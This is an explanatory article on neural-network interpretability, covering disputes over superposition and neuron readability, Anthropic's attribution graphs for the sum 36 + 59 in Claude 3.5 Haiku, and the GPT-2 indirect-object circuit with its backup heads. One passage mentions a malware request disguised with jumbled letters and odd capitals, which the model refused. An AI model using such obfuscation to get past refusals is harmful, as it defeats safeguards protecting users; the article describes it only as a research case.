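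A network with random weights can have readable features, probably in part because the text itself has structure. A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so a feature that responds to that word is easy to find and describe. The researchers suggest that the input may already be in superposition and that a random network largely preserves it. The result doesn't show that the features found in trained models are meaningless. Some of them clearly come from learned computation, but researchers can't tell how many from a high average score. To find out, they need to compare the trained network with a random one or test what each feature does to the output.

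Transcoders, a related tool, imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations, and are the basis of the next case.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata suggests, as an alternative to superposition, that neurons group things because the things are related, even if the relation is hard to see. He calls the process recursive generalisation. His main example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only that the finished neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" might well call it polysemantic.

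Asking why these particular meanings share a neuron is pointless if superposition put them together, but it is the way to understand the neuron if recursive generalisation did. In that case, no second network is needed. Cammarata says that he helped to propose both accounts and that the field pursued superposition. Recursive generalisation, he says, was proposed in a forgotten part of a 2021 paper on image models.

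Some of his evidence comes from neurons that seemed polysemantic because of the limits of the tools he first used. One neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. Another neuron, which responds to the *Titanic*, seemed to respond to unrelated things as well, but often it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it covered only the text before the neuron's position.

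Cammarata ran a more systematic test by retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same, added later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones he found neurons for broader concepts, rather than the increased mixing of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

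This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not force the original network to mix unrelated things, if others agree with his judgements of what is interpretable. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general. The toy networks of 2022 also dropped features instead of overlapping them when the features were common, and features of everyday photographs may be common enough to be dropped in the same way.

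Cammarata also rejects the circuit that introduced many readers to superposition. *Zoom In* described a car detector whose signal appeared to spread across several dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example with the right structure.

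Some evidence from image models favours other units over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Dictionary features have also done better than neurons in tests of human perception. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the faults of an early architecture, but then his claim would depend on the network being studied.

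Another difficulty with the theory is that almost any two things can be linked by a chain of associations with enough steps. So the theory needs a measure of "related", such as how close a neuron's meanings are to each other compared with meanings drawn at random from different neurons. Watching a neuron change during training also helps, because it shows whether the intermediate steps happened. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

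### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 Cammarata helped start an OpenAI project to interpret neurons automatically. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used it to predict the neuron's activity on a piece of text. The explanation's score depended on how well the prediction matched the actual activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Cammarata writes in the essay that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

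He has now gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. He estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, but there he counts poles instead of neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. A neuron in GPT-2 XL produces a positive number when it is active and stays close to zero otherwise. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums of the residual stream. It passes one of them, the gate, through a function that suppresses negative values, then multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its fixed vector to the stream or subtract it.

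| Audit | What it counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation predicts the neuron's activity | About 1.7% on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90%, with 7% having two related jobs and 2–4% not yet understood |

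The figures of 1.7% and 90% don't show a rise in interpretability because they count different units, and thezvi, who thinks the work is important, makes the same point. Suppose that every neuron in a model did one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative. Every pole would then have one main job, even though every neuron had two.

The tests also differ. In 2023 an explanation had to predict a neuron's activity, and a failure could be due to GPT-4 rather than the neuron. OpenAI noted at the time that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose with a more capable explainer or repeated revision. The 2026 audits test whether a neuron has one main meaning, and a neuron could pass even if nobody could predict exactly when it would be active.

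Both GPT-2 XL figures are for the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient test or both. Sampling error is too small to explain it, because a random sample of 500 neurons has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

Counting weak activations makes a neuron look less tidy. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on such choices, and that he included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one. In some small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

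### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A critic can fairly ask what would count as two jobs if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job with an offshoot.

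He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. Even a perfectly described neuron can have an unexpected effect in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Raising the percentage of readable neurons would not resolve this worry, because it concerns combinations and anything the percentage doesn't cover.

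The technical paper that Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, partly answers the complaint about loose criteria. The team studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups, and each token passes through only a few of the groups. The team traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it seem similar. They then clustered these patterns into modes. A neuron that responds to varied texts but always plays the same part in the computation has one mode.

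They report that most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious claim than the essay's title.

The paper also tests written descriptions, as OpenAI did in 2023. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, which a judge model then used in several ways:

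- It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be recovered.
- It wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

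The last two results are impressive. A vague or wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations, and the simulation test measures the effect on the model's output, so it tests faithfulness and not just plausibility. The 95% figure is easier to achieve, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron, and a rough description such as "something about Colorado" is enough to rule that text out. The figure is also weak evidence that the descriptions would work for monitoring. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it is not, only about 16% of the passages the judge flags would activate the neuron.

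All of this comes from one company, which sells interpretability work and would benefit if the problem proved tractable. Head Topics quotes academics who point out that the essay had not been peer reviewed. Other researchers have since begun to test parts of the argument.

### What neurons write, and how many are needed

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model is asked to name a password-cracking tool, and also when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, and an existing automated description of when it is active didn't mention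 John.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They found that what a neuron adds has roughly the same meaning across most layers. But making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Other researchers have found circuits made of neurons that are as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features. So there is now support from outside Goodfire for treating neurons as useful units, at least in modern language models.

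Superposition may still occur in these models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One of her reasons is that space is scarcer in the stream. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all write to a stream of just 1,600 numbers at each position. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles in that space, so the vectors that the neurons write have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would outweigh the benefit. If she is right, Cammarata could be largely correct about neurons, but researchers would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the stream.

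Even if every neuron is readable, an explanation also has to be short enough to read. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token in the experts the model had chosen, or 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and removed the rest. They left one always-active expert untouched. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models of different sizes and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary models, where every token passes through every neuron, larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

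At 320 neurons a layer, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons to process one token. If 3% of them were not yet understood, which is within the range Cammarata gives for Qwen3-32B, 384 neurons would be unexplained. Anyone explaining the output would still have to work out what the other 12,416 were doing together.

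## 36 + 59: tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how the many active parts of a language model combine to produce one output. It replaces neurons with transcoder features and produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mainly on an 18-layer research model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

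One example traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the sum 36 + 59, which the model answers correctly without writing out any working. Readers can check the arithmetic themselves, so they can more easily judge what the method leaves out at each step.

### Building a stand-in for the model

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accuracy and penalises active features, but accuracy is measured across all layers at once. Anthropic's largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

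Training one takes a lot of computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a version with 5 million features for an open 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Other groups can now train their own with open-source software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026).

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which Ameisen and colleagues could see in the longer one. If the original model also works that way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

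The researchers then build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which the transcoder's outputs replace those of the MLPs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, with a match rate this low, an explanation of the replacement model could easily be wrong about the original. Haiku's transcoder is less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

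To close the gap, the researchers correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, measure how far each imitated output is from the real one, and add the difference as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

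The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for only 8. The error term adds the missing 2 without explaining where it came from. The corrected model keeps that term at 2 whatever else changes, even though in the original model it may depend on the input a researcher is trying to trace.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

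With so much held constant, the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, with invented numbers, a feature might receive 2 × 1.5 = 3 from one source, 4 × (−0.5) = −2 from another and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 1.5. If the total is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active.

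Contributions add up here only because the graph holds constant most of what makes them interact in the original model.

The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output, directly and through other nodes, and removes the weakest nodes. At the default settings, it typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

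Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. On a prompt that asked for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could make all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

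The published diagrams, which are what most people will read, are smaller still. They leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, so the 20% loss applies only to the pruned graph.

### How Haiku gets 95

The full prompt was "calc: 36+59=". In the diagram, one route computes the answer's last digit and another computes its approximate size.

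| Route | Information about the two numbers | Lookup-table feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | Rough values of both | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

Another route has intermediate precision. The routes combine in features for sums ending in 95 and then in the output. Neither result in the table gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

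The lookup-table features respond to particular combinations of inputs, much like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose that a feature receives an input p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both of these would be positive:

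p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3).

Adding them together and rearranging gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0,

so at least one of the bracketed totals is positive. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. Lookup-table features solve this by detecting the pairs first, so that a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same result.

Even in arithmetic, the features were hard to label correctly. The researchers could check each feature against every sum of two numbers below 100, which isn't possible for most topics. When they relied on examples of ordinary text instead, they made many mistakes. In one case they thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next.

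### Suppressing the 6

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about Haiku are still hypotheses. To test them, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its original value and recorded the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

Suppressing the "_6" features, which respond to a number ending in 6, weakened the whole last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself while keeping the approximate size of the original answer. When the "_9" features were suppressed instead, Haiku answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

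The researchers rightly advise caution about this numerology. If suppression simply made the last digit random, at least one of the two results would fit the doubling explanation 19% of the time. The tests better support the basic claim that the last digit and the size have separate routes, because in both cases the last digit changed and the first digit stayed at 9. Suppressing the features for the approximate values weakened the size route and left the last-digit route alone. When the researchers suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had the approximate size.

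Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label therefore seems to describe what the feature does, not just the kind of prompt in which they first found it.

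### What the interventions can confirm

In some of these tests, the target feature was almost certain to respond as predicted, because the researchers computed the direct edge from fixed weights and then tested it by changing the source feature while holding the attention weights fixed. Indirect effects are more informative, such as a change in the answer after an intervention several steps earlier. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

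Each feature writes to many layers, so the researchers had to choose which layer to intervene at, and they typically reported results for the one with the largest effect. They set features to negative values because setting them to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues think zero often wasn't enough because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested knock-on effects more directly in the Qwen-3 family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The graphs contained features for the planned word. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had been getting it wrong. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and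 Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so that the planned-word features could affect the output only directly. This suggests that part of the effect passes through intermediate features in the graph, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

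A stricter test compared how the corrected replacement model and the original responded to the same change. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over later layers the directions gradually drifted apart, and the sizes of the effects could differ greatly. A graph is therefore a better guide to steps a few layers apart than to effects across the whole model. Larger transcoders did not fix the mismatch, and in some tests they were slightly worse.

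### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers often compare graphs using two scores that run from 0 to 1. To calculate the scores, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

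Suppose that an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature in turn gets half its input from a prompt token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for steps that are only partly explained.

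The completeness score can also measure how much a graph loses when it is pruned. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to several sizes and counted everything they removed as error.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 27 makes the graph far more legible but reduces the score by a third.

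*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. So about 62% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features alone, and on average about 90% of the input to an important node came from sources other than error nodes. The scores can differ this much because small gaps accumulate along a path. If each step were 90% explained, a five-step path would be 59% explained.

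Their method allows exactly 360 active features for each token, which the transcoder can divide among the model's 36 layers in any way. A transcoder trained with a method closer to Anthropic's scored 0.589 and 0.897 on the same prompts, so the improvement is modest. Anthropic's published scores come from different models and prompts, so comparing them with these figures wouldn't show how much the field has progressed.

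Neither score measures whether the graph matches the original model's mechanism. Both are calculated from the graph, without any intervention on the original model, so a transcoder that produced the right values through the wrong mechanism could still score well. The transcoder closer to Anthropic's method had the worst reconstruction of the four that Zhuo and colleagues compared, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute that score to its larger number of active features (452 per token), which created more paths for influence.

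Cross-layer transcoders may even encourage such mismatches. Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2026 critique by Lange and others, who argue that the training rewards unfaithful circuits. They observe that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the third layer had an average of 13.8 active features per token and the last had 0.9, because earlier features were already supplying part of the last layers' output. A graph could therefore show an early feature directly affecting the answer when the original model had recomputed something in between.

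### When the graph gives no explanation

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. The examples they published are the successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On a good prompt, an experienced researcher can spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing it takes longer.

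Error nodes sometimes hide the important part of a computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with jumbled letters and odd capitals, Haiku refused it. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though the absence of a feature can explain an answer. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default when it gets a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing why these features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them by default. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works only if someone already has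 an idea of what to compare.

### The problem with frozen attention

A small example shows what can go missing when the researchers freeze attention. Suppose that an attention head reads from two positions, with values 4 and 0, and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

Suppose also that some feature raises the first attention weight to 0.75. Without it, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 2 instead of 3, so the feature is responsible for a third of the result. But the graph treats the weights as fixed, so it attributes all 3 units to whatever produced the value 4 and none to the feature that raised the weight.

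The usual interventions wouldn't reveal the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights at their original values during their tests too, so removing the feature would leave the output at 3 and appear to confirm that the feature has no effect.

This matters whenever the hard part of a task is deciding where in the text to look. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph correctly traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but didn't explain why the model picked that word, though researchers already understood the likely mechanism from much smaller models. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

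This problem matters less for addition, because the model can easily find the two numbers and the interesting part is mostly what it does with them. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central. They report many other prompts for which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offered a partial solution. The researchers break down a head's attention scores before the head converts them into weights. Each score is computed from a query and a key, which come from the residual streams at their respective positions. A sparse autoencoder can describe each residual stream as a sum of features plus an error. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into contributions from pairs of features,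 with one feature from the query's position and one from the key's. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs, so the researchers look only at the largest contributions.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. This took interventions on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, probably because the other heads had been compensating.

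In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. Suppressing these features there and adding them to a different option changed the model's answer. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

The method also showed which attention heads the inputs travelled through, which the older graphs could not. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two questions had broadly similar inputs from the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers. But the inputs came through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these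 heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the colour in the question.

Explaining a score does not fully explain an attention weight, because positions compete for attention. In the example with values 4 and 0, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 correspond to scores of about 1.1 and 0. If the second score also rose to 1.1, both weights would be 0.5, even though the first position had not changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from the alternatives. They also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. As a result, the graph may be less readable or apply more narrowly to one prompt.

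Other groups have tried different approaches. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few readable components in the space that queries and keys share. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added attention nodes to the graphs, and Neuronpedia users can now generate such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, according to the site's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

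*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, by training GPT-2 further so that its heads use far fewer connections between positions. Over ten graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. The simpler graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

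### Graphs for images and other models

Many newer studies still freeze attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) uses a standard open-source library that treats attention and normalisation as constants. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images as well as text. It uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and human experts still work out the final circuit from the graph by hand.

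*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text. The graph can show where information flows between parts of the image and the prompt, but not why the model attends where it does. It begins after a separate network has encoded the prompt, so it doesn't show how the words became the model's input. It also omits the last 41 of the model's 57 blocks, so if a feature affects the picture only through those blocks, the graph doesn't show that effect.

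## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: backup parts and disputed faithfulness scores

Most attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they explain little about tasks that depend mainly on attention. The best-known circuit in a language model consists entirely of attention heads and covers a whole family of prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found it by intervening directly on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, rather than on a replacement model.

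### How GPT-2 chooses "Mary"

The task is to complete a sentence with the right name. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right name is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

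This standard is lenient because it ignores every word except the two names. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of task, so the success rate probably depends a lot on the prompts and the scoring rule.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and writing down the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads together do roughly this. Each head matters only at certain positions in the text, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

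| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | At least 2 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | At least 2 | Produce the same signal using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
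| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backward from the output, using a technique they called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, such as the direct path from that head to the logits. The name movers stood out because replacing their direct contributions caused a large drop in the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

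The S-inhibition heads mostly carry the position of the repeated name. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. In the example, then, the signal mainly steers the name movers away from whichever name comes second in the sentence.

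If GPT-2 relies on detecting repeated names, a second "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The prediction held, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

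The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. GPT-2 could still do the task when the researchers removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones at once. The researchers did not work out what those layers contribute.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started copying the name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had closely resembled ordinary name movers, while the other four had behaved in various ways.

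Backup heads make it hard to measure how important a head is. In an invented example, a main head contributes 3 to the output and a backup head contributes 0. When researchers remove the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 2, so the output falls by only 1.

| Heads removed | Main head | Backup head | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Main | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
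| Backup | 3 | – | 3 | 0 |
| Both | – | – | 0 | 3 |

The main head's direct contribution, meaning what it writes towards the answer in the intact model, is 3. Its importance as measured by ablation, meaning how much worse the model does without it, is only 1. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. Ablating only the backup has no effect, so the backup looks irrelevant, and the two heads' separate importance scores add up to 1 even though removing both makes the model worse by 3. Leave-one-out attribution fails in a similar way when either of two inputs is enough to produce an output.

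A circuit can match the full model and still omit parts that matter. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads. Measured by average logit difference, the smaller circuit was more faithful. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away.

The smaller circuit did much worse on the researchers' completeness test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Without its name movers, the smaller circuit has no heads left to copy the name, whereas the whole model behaves almost as before. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed whole classes of heads or random sets. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original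 difference of 3.56, so the larger circuit is incomplete too.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

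Researchers removed whole attention layers while a language model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The effect was strongest when they removed middle layers, where changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

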